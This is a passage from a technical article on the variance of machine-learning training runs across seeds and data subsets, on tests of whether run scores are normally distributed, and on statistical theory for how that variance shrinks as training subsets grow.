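Solving gives a = 1.5, b = 0.9 and c = 4.3, so the joint part, c, would be nearly two thirds of the total. These shares are very rough with five runs per condition, but they illustrate how each source can seem to account for almost all of the variance.

The joint part should be large if training is so sensitive that any small change leads to a different final network. Jordan replicated an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can make two networks' predictions differ as much as a new seed does, although this depended on the length of training. When that happens, varying any one source alone produces nearly the full spread.

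Image generators behave somewhat differently. *The FID Lottery* includes 24 runs that used the same seeds and differed only in rounding on parallel hardware. Their final weights typically differed by 5–6%, but the standard deviation of the score was only 0.047, about a ninth of its value when all the seeds varied. The deliberate sources of randomness had much larger effects, with standard deviations of 0.336 for the random noise added at each training step, 0.294 for the initial weights and 0.221 for the order of the data. These effects also overlap, but less than in the language-model experiment, because their variances add up to 29% more than the total rather than 63% more.

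The spread also depends on the benchmark. *Signal and Noise* trained ten language models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, all with about a billion parameters. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across either set of models also tended to have scores that fluctuated more between checkpoints late in a single run (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). This is consistent with much of the noise coming from properties of the benchmark, such as having few questions. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) had already found that, for models with around 7 billion parameters, having the model complete a text instead of choosing among lettered answers often reduced the variance.

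### Random selections of documents

None of these language-model experiments changed which documents the models were trained on. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* is more informative because it varied the selection of documents and the training seed separately, with three runs of each kind. Each model was trained on 70 billion tokens and scored by its average accuracy on seven tests of common sense and school science.

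Some selections were purely random. Others used DSIR, a method that also draws documents at random but favours those that resemble the test material. The documents came from FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, two large collections of web text. These are the standard deviations in percentage points:

| Source and method | Parameters | Across selections | Across training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, random | 1.34 billion | 0.26 | 0.41 |
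| FineWeb-Edu, random | 3.33 billion | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| FineWeb-Edu, DSIR | 1.34 billion | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| FineWeb-Edu, DSIR | 3.33 billion | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| DCLM, DSIR | 1.34 billion | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| DCLM, DSIR | 3.33 billion | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The scores for random selections from FineWeb-Edu don't establish a trend with model size, although the seed seems to matter more in the smaller model and the documents in the larger one. If two true variances are equal and each is estimated from three normally distributed scores, one estimate exceeds the other by a factor of x or more with probability 1/(1 + x) in each direction. For 0.41 against 0.26, the variance ratio x is about 2.5, and a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance 57% of the time. The reverse gap in the larger model has the 8% probability given earlier, but it is one of six comparisons.

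Pooling all six rows gives a standard deviation of 0.38 points across selections and 0.32 across seeds. If each true variance is the same in every row, the 95% interval for the ratio of selection variance to seed variance runs from about 0.4 to 4.8, so either could be larger.

More runs of the same kind would narrow that interval but would not isolate the subset variance. Changing the documents also changes what the model sees at each step, which can alter the course of training just as a new seed does. In the notation above, with documents in place of initial weights, the variance across runs with different selections estimates a + c, while the subset variance is only a. Even if no selection were better than any other when averaged over seeds, so that a = 0, selections and seeds could still produce similar standard deviations, as they do in the pooled figures. Separating a from c requires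 several seeds on each of several selections, as in the K × J design described earlier.

Three seeds can be enough to detect a large difference between two training methods. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models with 3 billion parameters benefit from training on artificial data before ordinary text. This extra training produced large gains on two language benchmarks, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, with all three seeds. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, its effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the scores of the models without it varied by 1.6 points. When an effect is small, even agreement among three seeds is weak evidence, because all three measured effects would have the same sign a quarter of the time if the method had no real effect.

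### When there are few labelled examples

The choice of training examples appears to matter more when there are few of them. Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on text classification tasks with 1,000 labelled examples, setting aside a fifth of them for validation. Their importance score is positive when varying one factor changes the results more than all the other factors together. Averaged over models and tasks, this score was 0.52 for how the data were split and 0.34 for which examples had labels, the two highest scores for fine-tuning.

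The 0.52 for data splits includes test-set noise, because a new split changes the test examples. The 0.34 for the choice of which examples to label is a better guide to subset variance, because that choice leaves the test set unchanged. On tasks with two classes, the scores were 0.25 for the order of the examples and 0.19 for the initial weights. On tasks with more classes, the score for order was −0.14, and the scores for initial weights were −0.30 with BERT and 0.04 with RoBERTa.

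These scores also include joint effects, because the standard deviation that the algorithm assigns to a factor includes variance the factor shares with others. When BERT judged the sentiment of sentences, the order scored 0.45 and the initial weights 0.33. If the factors acted separately, each of these two would have to supply more than half of the total variance, which is impossible. The 0.34 for labelled examples therefore probably overstates how much the choice of examples matters by itself.

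The overlap is even clearer for in-context learning. For Flan-T5 on the same sentiment task, changing the labelled examples gave a standard deviation of 2.13 points, changing the split gave 2.17, and changing the choice of prompt examples gave 2.12, compared with 2.24 overall. The three figures are probably similar because all three changes put different examples in the prompt, so the same effect is counted three times. The choice of prompt examples mattered less when there were more of them. For Zephyr-7B, the importance score for this choice fell from 0.39 with two examples per class to 0.02 with ten.

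## Are the scores normally distributed?

Some of the calculations so far, such as the confidence intervals for a standard deviation, assume that scores follow a normal distribution (a symmetric bell curve). The mean and standard deviation fully determine a normal distribution. About 95% of runs score within two standard deviations of the mean, and only about one in 740 scores more than three below it. If the scores aren't normally distributed, runs that far below the mean can be much more common.

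In 2015 Kaltenbacher and colleagues found no evidence against normality in any of their six groups of 100 scores. In 2026 Turan and colleagues, with 1,000 runs per subset size, rejected normality for about 94% of their distributions. These results can both be right, because tests can detect smaller departures from normality with more runs, and Turan and colleagues also used far smaller subsets, where the departures tend to be larger.

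### How the tests work

A goodness-of-fit test measures how far a set of scores is from a normal distribution, usually one with the same mean and standard deviation. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least that large if the scores come from a normal distribution. A researcher rejects normality when the p-value falls below a chosen level, usually 5%. Five tests are common, and each measures the distance differently.

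The *chi-square test* groups the scores into bins. If O is the number of scores in a bin and E is the number expected under the normal distribution, the distance is

χ² = sum over bins of (O − E)²/E

Suppose 100 scores fall into ten bins with an expected count of 10 each, and the actual counts are 12, 9, 7, 11, 10, 8, 13, 9, 12 and 9. The squared differences add up to 34, and dividing by the expected count gives χ² = 3.4. The p-value comes from comparing this with a chi-square distribution. MathWorks' *chi2gof* manual page gives the degrees of freedom as the number of bins minus one, minus the number of parameters estimated from the scores. Here that is 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, and the p-value is 0.85.

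The result of a chi-square test depends on how the scores are binned. *Chi-square goodness-of-fit test*, in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends bins with equal expected counts and suggests starting with about 2R^(2/5) bins for R scores, or 13 for 100 scores. The test also ignores the order of the bins, so it is weak at detecting skew because a steady tilt from the low bins to the high ones counts no more than random scatter of the same size.

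The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* avoids bins. For every value x, it compares the share of scores at or below x with the share expected under the normal distribution, and takes the largest gap. If the mean and standard deviation are fixed in advance, a gap above about 0.136 is significant at the 5% level for 100 scores. In practice, researchers estimate both from the same scores, which pulls the fitted curve towards the data and shrinks the gap. The Lilliefors correction therefore lowers the threshold to about 0.089, so a gap of 0.1 is significant with the correction but not without it.

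The *Anderson-Darling test* uses the same two curves but adds up the differences along their whole length, with extra weight on the tails. Sort the scores so that S₁ is the lowest and S_R the highest, and let F(S) be the fitted probability of a score of S or less. The distance is

A² = −R − (1/R) × sum over i of (2i − 1) × [ln F(Sᵢ) + ln(1 − F(S_{R+1−i}))]

A score far in a tail has a probability close to 0 or 1, which makes one of the logarithms large. NIST's *Anderson-Darling Test* illustrates this with 1,000 simulated values from each of several distributions. The threshold at the 5% level is 0.752. The test statistic was 0.26 for normal values, 5.85 for values from a symmetric distribution with heavier tails, and 83.4 for values from a strongly skewed one.

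The *Shapiro-Wilk test* compares the sorted scores with the values that a sorted normal sample would have on average. Its statistic is

W = (a₁S₁ + … + a_R S_R)² / [(S₁ − S̄)² + … + (S_R − S̄)²]

where the weights aᵢ depend only on R and are largest for the extreme scores. The course notes *The Shapiro-Wilk and Related Tests for Normality* (2015) explain that W is close to a squared correlation between the actual and expected sorted values. A value near 1 means a good fit. How near it must be depends on the number of runs: at the 5% level, the threshold is about 0.975 for 100 scores and 0.997 for 1,000.

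The *D'Agostino-Pearson test* uses only the skewness and excess kurtosis of the scores. Skewness is the average of ((S − μ)/σ)³. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative when the long tail is on the low side. Excess kurtosis, the measure of tail weight used earlier, is the average of ((S − μ)/σ)⁴, minus 3. In normal samples, their standard errors are about √(6/R) and √(24/R). The simplest test based on these two numbers, the Jarque-Bera test, divides each by its standard error, squares the results and adds them. The sum should exceed 5.99 in 5% of large normal samples, but the course notes cite simulations in which the correct threshold was only 3.26 for 20 values and 5.46 for 800. The D'Agostino-Pearson test first transforms the two numbers, which makes it more accurate in small samples. Both tests can miss a non-normal distribution whose skewness and excess kurtosis are zero.

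### The results from 2015 and 2026

Kaltenbacher and colleagues applied the chi-square and Anderson-Darling tests to each group of 100 scores. These are their p-values:

| Score | Lines per subset | Chi-square | Anderson-Darling |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec accuracy | 1 million | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| word2vec accuracy | 5 million | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| word2vec accuracy | 10 million | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Perplexity | 1 million | 0.30 | 0.49 |
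| Perplexity | 5 million | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Perplexity | 10 million | 0.24 | 0.34 |

No test rejected normality, even at the 10% level, which makes rejection easier than the usual 5%. The p-values for perplexity are lower, but they are not significant even when combined. Fisher's method, which combines independent p-values into one, gives 0.29 for the three Anderson-Darling results on perplexity.

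With 100 scores per group, the tests did not detect a departure from a normal distribution. Kaltenbacher and colleagues concluded from this that the scores are normally distributed, which is a stronger claim than the tests support.

Turan and colleagues tested scores from ten types of classifier on ten datasets of 150 to 4,970 examples. At the 5% level, they rejected normality for about 94% of the distributions with the Shapiro-Wilk test and 89% with the D'Agostino-Pearson test. If all the distributions had been normal, about 5% would have failed each test.

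The 94% figure is an underestimate. In 4.2% of the distributions, every run had the same score, so the test could not work, and Turan and colleagues counted these as normal. Excluding them raises the non-normal share to about 98%.

They used three other scores besides accuracy. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier loss is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The table shows how often they rejected normality for each, averaged over the ten datasets, along with the median shape of the distributions at the largest subset sizes:

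| Score | Normality rejected | Median skewness | Median excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| AUC | 90% | −2.40 | 8.23 |
| Brier loss | 94% | −0.99 | −0.72 |
| Cross-entropy | 96% | −0.61 | −0.72 |

The rejection rate depended somewhat on the classifier. Normality was rejected for 99.6% of the accuracy distributions from AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers. The rate was lowest for quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a normal distribution to each class, at 86% for accuracy and 69% for AUC. Unequal class sizes mattered less. For AUC, the rejection rate was 93% on datasets with unequal classes and 87% on the others. For accuracy, it was 97% and 94%.

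Tuning each model's settings did not generally make the accuracy scores more normally distributed. With a fixed test set, tuning raised the share of non-normal accuracy distributions for three of four classifiers. The largest increase was for random forests, from 98% to 100%. For the fourth classifier, linear discriminant analysis, the share fell from 99.8% to 99.5%. These changes are small compared with the differences between individual learning curves.

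The differences between two classifiers' scores were not reliably normal either. When the models were untuned and the test set varied, Turan and colleagues rejected normality for 85% of the paired differences in accuracy and 81% of those in AUC. For tuned models on a fixed test set, the figures were 99% and 98%. The paired t-test, a standard way to compare two methods, assumes that these differences are normal.

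### How much is due to the number of runs?

The standard error of skewness is √(6/100), or 0.24, with 100 runs and 0.08 with 1,000. A test at the 10% level would detect a true skewness of 0.3, a slight lean to one side, about a third of the time with 100 runs and 99% of the time with 1,000. With 100 runs, the skewness would have to be about 0.6 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 2015 scores could therefore have been mildly skewed without anyone noticing.

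The scores could not all have been normally distributed on every scale. Perplexity is the exponential of an average loss, so if the loss is normally distributed, perplexity is skewed. If the loss had a standard deviation of 0.05, perplexity would have a skewness of about 0.15, which we would rarely detect with 100 runs.

Very small samples make the problem extreme. Goto (2024), in *Variation in prediction accuracy due to randomness in data division*, trained 33,600 models to predict diabetes and wanted to use a formula that assumes normal scores. To check the assumption, Goto applied the Shapiro-Wilk test to three scores, obtained a p-value of 0.38 and went ahead. For three scores, the formula for W simplifies to

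W = 0.75 / (t² − t + 1)

where t is the position of the middle score, from 0 at the lowest score to 1 at the highest. The test rejects normality at the 5% level only if W is below 0.772, which requires t to be below 0.03 or above 0.97. If the lowest score were 60 and the highest 70, the middle one would have to be below 60.3 or above 69.7. Almost any three scores pass.

But the number of runs is only part of the explanation, because 100 runs are often enough to reject normality. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained neural networks 100 times each on the same data with different seeds. The Shapiro-Wilk test rejected normality for 71 of 122 distributions: 12 of 28 in image classification and 59 of 94 in forecasting tasks such as predicting road traffic and weather.

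Coakley and Gundersen also asked whether more than half of the distributions were non-normal. For image classification they found no evidence of this, but that does not suggest that the scores were normal. If all 28 distributions had been normal, one or two rejections would have been typical, but there were 12.

### Small test sets and small subsets

Accuracy on m test questions can only take values that are multiples of 1/m, so it is never exactly normal. One of the datasets that Turan and colleagues used has medical records of 768 women, some with diabetes. If 30% of the records form the test set, accuracy moves in steps of 1/230, or 0.43 percentage points. Rounding a score to steps of size h adds about h²/12 to its variance. For scores that would otherwise be exactly normal with standard deviation σ, this lowers W to about

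1 / (1 + h²/(12σ²))

If σ is 2 points, W is about 0.996. That is just below the threshold for rejecting normality with 1,000 runs but far above the threshold with 100, so rounding alone could cause a rejection in the larger experiment and have no visible effect in the smaller one. On the 150-example dataset, the test set has 45 examples, so scores change in steps of 2.2 points. If σ is 3 points, W falls to about 0.956, which is low enough to reject normality even with 100 runs.

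The word2vec test had thousands of questions, so rounding could not have noticeably affected the 2015 accuracies. Rounding cannot be the main reason for the 2026 result, because Turan and colleagues rejected normality about as often for cross-entropy and the Brier loss, which depend on predicted probabilities and usually vary much more finely than accuracy.

The size of the training subsets probably matters more. Of the 768 women, 500 did not have diabetes. A classifier trained on one record will typically assign that record's class to everyone. Its accuracy is then either about 65%, if the record came from a woman without diabetes, or about 35%. With five records, 12% of random subsets still contain only one class, and with ten records 1.3% do, which is enough to produce a small group of unusually poor runs.

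Turan and colleagues found that the scores of quadratic discriminant analysis on a software-defect dataset formed two separate peaks at a subset size of one. Across their experiments, rejections of normality became less common as the subsets grew. The smallest subsets of 2015 had a million lines. By the central limit theorem, a score that depends on averages over that much text tends towards a normal distribution, although a loss near its minimum can stay skewed at any subset size.

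### When runs fall into two groups

Larger subsets do not always remove the second peak. One simple classifier's scores on the same software-defect data still had two peaks at 100 examples. Tuning improved the average score of quadratic discriminant analysis but added a peak near the untuned model's performance, which suggests that the tuning sometimes failed.

Language models can split in the same way. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Training large models from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they took a finished model with 500 million parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture.

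When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most models scored near zero because they had not relearned how to answer in the required format. When it made up more than 20%, all 80 models scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or higher, so the average would be close to very few models' actual scores.

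Accuracy can create such a split artificially, because each answer counts as either right or wrong even if the model's probabilities change smoothly. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the loss on the MMLU answers. The two groups remained, and Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the data are from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave p < 0.001.

The general language-modelling loss across 80 seeds, by contrast, had one peak and was nearly symmetric. The 2015 perplexities also measured general predictive quality, which may help explain why they looked normal. A researcher who checks only the loss could therefore miss a split in what the models can do.

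Zhao and colleagues also found split scores among small language models they trained from scratch. The task was to turn English statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences where the two rules give different answers, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%. The three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%, so in this case the larger models' scores were further from a normal distribution.

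### Earlier results on neural networks

Before the large experiments of 2026, the evidence was mixed. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension model 370 times, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. The Anderson-Darling test did not reject normality at the 5% level for either model's scores. With 370 runs, the standard error of skewness is 0.13, so a strong skew would have shown up.

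With the reading model's settings also chosen at random, the scores from 197 runs had a clear negative skew, and their standard deviation rose from 0.94 to 2.48 percentage points. A likely reason is that a bad choice of settings can lower accuracy far more than a good choice can raise it. The shape of the distribution therefore depends on what varies between runs as well as on the model.

*Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties* (2022) varied both the seed and the data split, and found that the distribution of accuracies was asymmetric and not close to normal. It did not determine whether the asymmetry came from the training process or from the overlap between the training sets.

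### How large are the departures?

Accuracy on a finite test set is never exactly normally distributed, because it must lie between 0 and 100% and changes in steps. The Shapiro-Wilk test is *consistent*, which means that with enough runs it will reject any distribution that is not exactly normal. A rejection from 1,000 runs therefore gives little information about how far the distribution is from normal.

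Turan and colleagues, for example, rejected normality slightly more often for accuracy than for AUC, but at the largest subset sizes the median skewness was −0.12 for accuracy and −2.40 for AUC. A skewness of −0.12 is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero even with 1,000 runs, and it would be hard to see on a histogram. (Some of the individual distributions were more skewed, and a median near zero can hide skews in both directions.) A skewness of −2.40 is severe. It is larger in absolute value than the skewness of an exponential distribution, which is 2 and reflects a peak at one end and a long tail at the other. With 100 runs, −2.40 would be almost ten standard errors from zero, so a departure that large in the 2015 scores would almost certainly have been detected.

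Coakley and Gundersen used the value of W to judge how far a distribution was from normal. They called a distribution approximately normal if W was at least 0.98, mildly non-normal between 0.95 and 0.98, and substantively non-normal below 0.95. Of the 71 distributions that failed the test, 32 were mildly non-normal and 39 substantively non-normal, and 37 of those 39 came from forecasting. None of the 71 could have counted as approximately normal, because with 100 runs the test only rejects when W is below about 0.975. With 1,000 runs, a distribution with W between 0.98 and 0.997 would fail the test and still count as approximately normal. Turan and colleagues report how often the test rejected normality but not the values of W, so it is unclear how many of the distributions that failed were approximately normal by this standard.

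### When does it matter?

Normality matters most for claims about unusually good or bad runs. In an invented example, method A's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 1. Method B's scores follow the same distribution, except that one run in 20 fails and scores about 50.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 78.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 6.6 |
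| Mean − 2 standard deviations | 78 | 65.3 |
| Score that 2.5% of runs fall below | 78.0 | 50 |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 82 | 91.7 |
| Score that 2.5% of runs exceed | 82.0 | 81.9 |

The normal formula makes B's bad runs look much better than they are. It also makes B's good runs look better than A's, though B has no advantage over A, because failures increase the standard deviation and a larger standard deviation makes high scores more likely under the formula.

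This may partly explain why Turan and colleagues found that the ranking of classifiers depended so much on the statistic. They ranked tuned models by the mean plus two standard deviations and again by the 0.975 quantile, the score that 2.5% of runs exceed. The top three models or their order differed 94% of the time for accuracy and 90% for AUC. When they compared the mean minus two standard deviations with the 0.025 quantile, the figures were 40% and 44%. Rankings by the mean and by the median differed 42% and 44% of the time.

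Some of these changes would happen even if all the scores were normal. Any swap within the top three counts as a change, even between two classifiers that are almost equal. Such classifiers would sometimes swap places by chance, because the estimated quantiles are uncertain: with 1,000 normal scores, the standard error of the 0.975 quantile is about 8% of a standard deviation. Turan and colleagues do not say how often this would happen with normal scores.

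Quantiles can still show differences that the mean does not. On an obesity dataset, quadratic discriminant analysis had a higher mean accuracy than logistic regression with more than about 100 training examples, but it needed more than 200 to have a higher 5% quantile. On another dataset, its mean accuracy rose steadily from the start, but its lower quantile stayed flat until 40 examples, so adding data up to that point did not improve the worst runs.

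Normality matters much less for the mean of many runs. If single scores have skewness g, the average of R independent runs has skewness g/√R. With AUC's median skewness of −2.40, the average of 100 runs has a skewness of only −0.24, so the usual confidence interval for the mean works reasonably well.

The average of five runs still has a skewness of −1.07, and the interval can be badly wrong. Method B's failures are as rare as the low-accuracy cluster considered earlier, so five runs usually include none. The scores then look like method A's, and a typical 95% interval runs from 78.8 to 81.2, which misses B's true mean of 78.5. A goodness-of-fit test on those five scores would not detect the problem, because they include no failures.

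Heavy tails make estimates of the standard deviation less precise, however many runs are used. The median excess kurtosis of AUC is 8.23. At that value, 50 runs give the standard deviation to within about 23%, compared with 10% for normal scores, and reaching 10% takes about 256 runs. An experiment that tracks how the spread of AUC changes with subset size could therefore need five times as many runs as the normal formula suggests.

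## How fast should the spread shrink as subsets grow, according to theory?

Models trained on larger random subsets should score more alike, because larger random samples resemble one another more closely. Statistical theory usually predicts that the variance shrinks as a power law, proportional to n^(−a), where n is the subset size and a is the *variance exponent*. Doubling the subset size halves the variance when a = 1, which lowers the standard deviation by 29%, and quarters the variance when a = 2, which halves the standard deviation. Both exponents follow from the same standard result about fitted parameters.

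### From parameters to scores

Take a model with one parameter. Training picks the value θ̂ that minimizes the average loss on the n training examples. Let θ* be the value that minimizes L, the average loss over the whole population. At θ̂ the slope of the training loss is zero. If H is the curvature of the loss at θ*, then for θ̂ close to θ*,

0 ≈ (slope of the training loss at θ*) + H(θ̂ − θ*)

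The slope of the training loss at θ* is an average of n independent terms, one per example. Its mean is zero because θ* minimizes the population loss. If a single term has variance G, the average has variance G/n, and solving for θ̂ gives

Var(θ̂) ≈ G/(H²n)

By the central limit theorem, θ̂ is also close to normally distributed. *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (Ostrovskii and Bach, 2018) gives the version for d parameters, where the matrices G and H do not depend on n.

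Now suppose the score is some smooth function g of the parameter. Close to θ*, it changes by about g′(θ*) times the change in the parameter, so

Var(score) ≈ g′(θ*)² × G/(H²n)

This approximation is called the *delta method*. It gives an exponent of 1 and nearly normal scores.

The approximation fails when g′(θ*) = 0, and this happens in an important case. If the score is the population value of the loss that training minimizes, its slope at θ* is zero by definition. The first term that matters is then the quadratic one:

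L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≈ ½H(θ̂ − θ*)²

The square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance v has variance 2v². Substituting v = G/(H²n) gives a score variance of G²/(2H²n²), which shrinks as 1/n², so the exponent is 2. The scores are also skewed, because an imperfect parameter can only raise the loss above its minimum.

A spam filter with a single parameter shows both cases. For every email, it predicts the same probability of spam, equal to the share of spam among its n training emails. These emails are drawn from a population that is half spam, so the share has variance 0.25/n. The score is the log-loss (cross-entropy). If 70% of the test emails are spam, the slope of the score at 0.5 is −0.8, and the standard deviation of the score is about 0.4/√n. If half the test emails are spam, as in the training population, the slope is zero and the standard deviation is about 0.71/n. Going from 100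 to 400 training emails halves the standard deviation in the first case, from 0.04 to 0.02, but quarters it in the second, from 0.0071 to 0.0018. A mismatch between training and test data can change the exponent of n as well as the average score.

### Many parameters

For a model with d parameters that is *well-specified*, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities, the quadratic case has a simple form known as Wilks' theorem. As n grows, 2n times the excess log-loss (the amount above the minimum) approaches a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean d, variance 2d and skewness √(8/d), so the excess log-loss has

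mean d/(2n), standard deviation √(d/2)/n, skewness √(8/d)

With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, the mean excess is 0.005, the standard deviation is 0.0022 and the skewness is 0.89. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, the mean excess is again 0.005, but the standard deviation is only 0.00022 and the skewness 0.09. The skewness is smaller because with more parameters the excess is a sum of many independent contributions. More data alone would not reduce it.

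If no setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities, the exponent is still 2 but the constant changes. Ostrovskii and Bach replace d in the formula for the mean with an *effective dimension*, which depends on G and H. In one of their examples, a model estimates a mean and assumes the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is σ, the effective dimension is σ². For σ = 3, both the mean and the standard deviation of the excess loss are nine times as large as the one-parameter formula predicts.

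### A worked example with a finite test set

In practice nobody can compute the population loss, and the loss on a finite test set has its minimum slightly away from θ*. Its slope at θ* is therefore small but not zero, so both kinds of variance are present.

The simplest example is estimating a mean. The training data are n numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The model predicts their average, x̄, and its score is the average squared error on m fixed test points, whose average is ȳ. The score separates into two parts:

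score = (1/m) × [sum of (yⱼ − ȳ)² over the test points] + (ȳ − x̄)²

The first part does not depend on the training data. To find the variance of the second, write δ = ȳ − μ for the test set's error and u = x̄ − μ for the training set's error. Then

(ȳ − x̄)² = δ² − 2δu + u²

Over training draws, δ is constant and u is normal with mean zero and variance s²/n. The term −2δu has variance 4δ²s²/n, and u² has variance 2s⁴/n². The two terms are uncorrelated because u is as likely to be positive as negative. The average of δ² over possible test sets is s²/m, so on average

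Var(score) = 2s⁴/n² + 4s⁴/(nm)

The first term dominates for small training subsets and the second for large ones. They are equal at n = m/2. The local exponent, which is the slope of the variance on a log-log plot with its sign reversed, is

a = 1 + m/(m + 2n)

With s = 1, m = 1,000 and a test set whose δ² has the average value of 1/1,000, the results are:

| Subset size n | 2s⁴/n² (millionths) | 4s⁴/(nm) (millionths) | Standard deviation | Local exponent | Skewness |
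|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 400 | 0.143 | 1.98 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 200 | 40 | 0.0155 | 1.83 | 2.80 |
| 500 | 8 | 8 | 0.0040 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 0.0024 | 1.33 | 2.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.00065 | 1.05 | 0.91 |

On a log-log plot, a line through the first and last rows has a slope of −1.56. This slope depends on the range of subset sizes and the size of the test set, and is not the exponent of either term. The skewness falls slowly, and the scores are still visibly skewed at n = 10,000.

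The exponent can also differ between test sets drawn from the same population. For one test set in ten, δ is by chance so small that the second term is less than 2% of its average, and the exponent then stays close to 2 until n is about 30 times m.

The same calculation for a well-specified model with d parameters gives a log-loss variance of about d/(2n²) + d/(nm). The two terms are again equal at n = m/2, for any d.

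If each run used new test points, the variance in the worked example would gain a third term, 2s⁴/m. This term is 0.002 here, and the corresponding standard deviation of 0.045 is larger than every value in the table except the first. Since the term does not depend on n, the measured exponent would fall towards zero.

### Accuracy on a fixed test set

Accuracy on a fixed test set changes in jumps, so the delta method does not apply to it directly. For a task with two classes, a different argument gives the exponent. Suppose two models trained on different subsets disagree on D of the m test questions. Exactly one model is right on each of those D questions. If each model is equally likely to be the right one, the difference between their accuracies has variance D/m², and each accuracy has half that variance, D/(2m²).

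Models disagree on questions near the boundary between the classes. The boundary typically moves by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so D is also proportional to 1/√n, and the exponent is only ½. For example, if models trained on 100 examples disagree on 40 of 1,000 questions, each model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. With 100 times as many training examples (10,000), they would disagree on about four questions, and the standard deviation would fall by a factor of only 3.2, to 0.14 points.

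This part of the variance comes from the finite test set. With unlimited questions, accuracy would behave like the smooth scores above. For a well-specified model, its exponent would be 2, because the true probabilities also give the best possible accuracy, and its long tail would be on the low side. On a fixed test set, the slower-shrinking term eventually dominates as subsets grow.

### The floor set by the seed

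So far the only randomness in training has been the choice of examples. If the seed also changes the score, and its effect does not shrink with n, the total variance is

Var(score) = C/n^a + W

where C/n^a is the subset variance and W is the seed variance. However large the subsets are, the variance cannot fall below W. Here is an invented example with a subset variance of 100/n and a seed variance of 0.04, both in squared percentage points:

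| Subset size n | Subset variance | Seed variance | Standard deviation | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The true exponent of the subset variance is 1 throughout, but a line through the first and third rows gives 0.66. A researcher can subtract the seed variance by training several seeds on each subset, although this becomes harder as the subset variance shrinks. At n = 10,000, for example, the subset variance is 0.01, and 20 subsets with five seeds each would estimate it with a standard error of 0.006.

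There is no floor when the seed cannot affect the result, as when the loss has a single minimum and training always reaches it. Neural networks trained with different seeds can end up with different parameters, and the seed variance W may change with n, so treating it as constant is only an approximation.

### Running out of pool

Drawing subsets without replacement from a finite training pool has the opposite effect and makes the spread shrink too quickly. Suppose a score behaves like an average over the n training examples. In a pool of N examples, let σ² be the variance of a single draw. Two draws without replacement are slightly negatively correlated, because the second cannot repeat the first. If all N examples are drawn, their sum is always the same, so its variance is zero:

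Nσ² + N(N − 1) × covariance = 0

The covariance of any two draws is therefore −σ²/(N − 1). For an average of n draws,

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1) × covariance]/n² = (σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

Writing S² = Nσ²/(N − 1), which is the pool's variance with the usual divisor of N − 1, turns this into

Var(average) = (S²/n)(1 − n/N)

The *finite-pool factor* 1 − n/N is close to 1 when the subset is a small part of the pool. The largest subsets had 2015 lines, about 8% of the pool, so the factor lowered their standard deviation by only about 4%. At 70% of the pool, the variance across subsets is 30% of the variance across new datasets of the same size. At n = N it is zero, even if a new dataset would give a very different score.

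The factor also makes the exponent look larger than it is. When the true exponent is 1, the local exponent is 1/(1 − n/N), which reaches 2 when the subset is half the pool. Zhan and colleagues use six pools of 3,500 to 36,691 examples, with subsets of up to 2,000. With a true exponent of 1, going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples would give an apparent exponent of 1.74 in the smallest pool and 1.04 in the largest.

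For a score with an exponent of 2, such as the population loss, the factor is closer to 1. By the law of total variance, the variance within one pool is the variance across entirely new datasets minus the part that all subsets of the pool share. With an exponent of 1, the shared part is proportional to 1/N, and 1/n − 1/N = (1/n)(1 − n/N), so the factor is 1 − n/N. With an exponent of 2, the shared part is proportional to 1/N², so the factor is 1 − (n/N)². When each subset is half the pool, the variance is 75% of its value across new datasets, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1.

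Dividing the measured subset variance by the right factor estimates the variance across new datasets. Dividing the total variance would also inflate the seed variance, which does not shrink as n approaches N. No correction works at n = N, because every subset is then the whole pool and the subset variance is zero.

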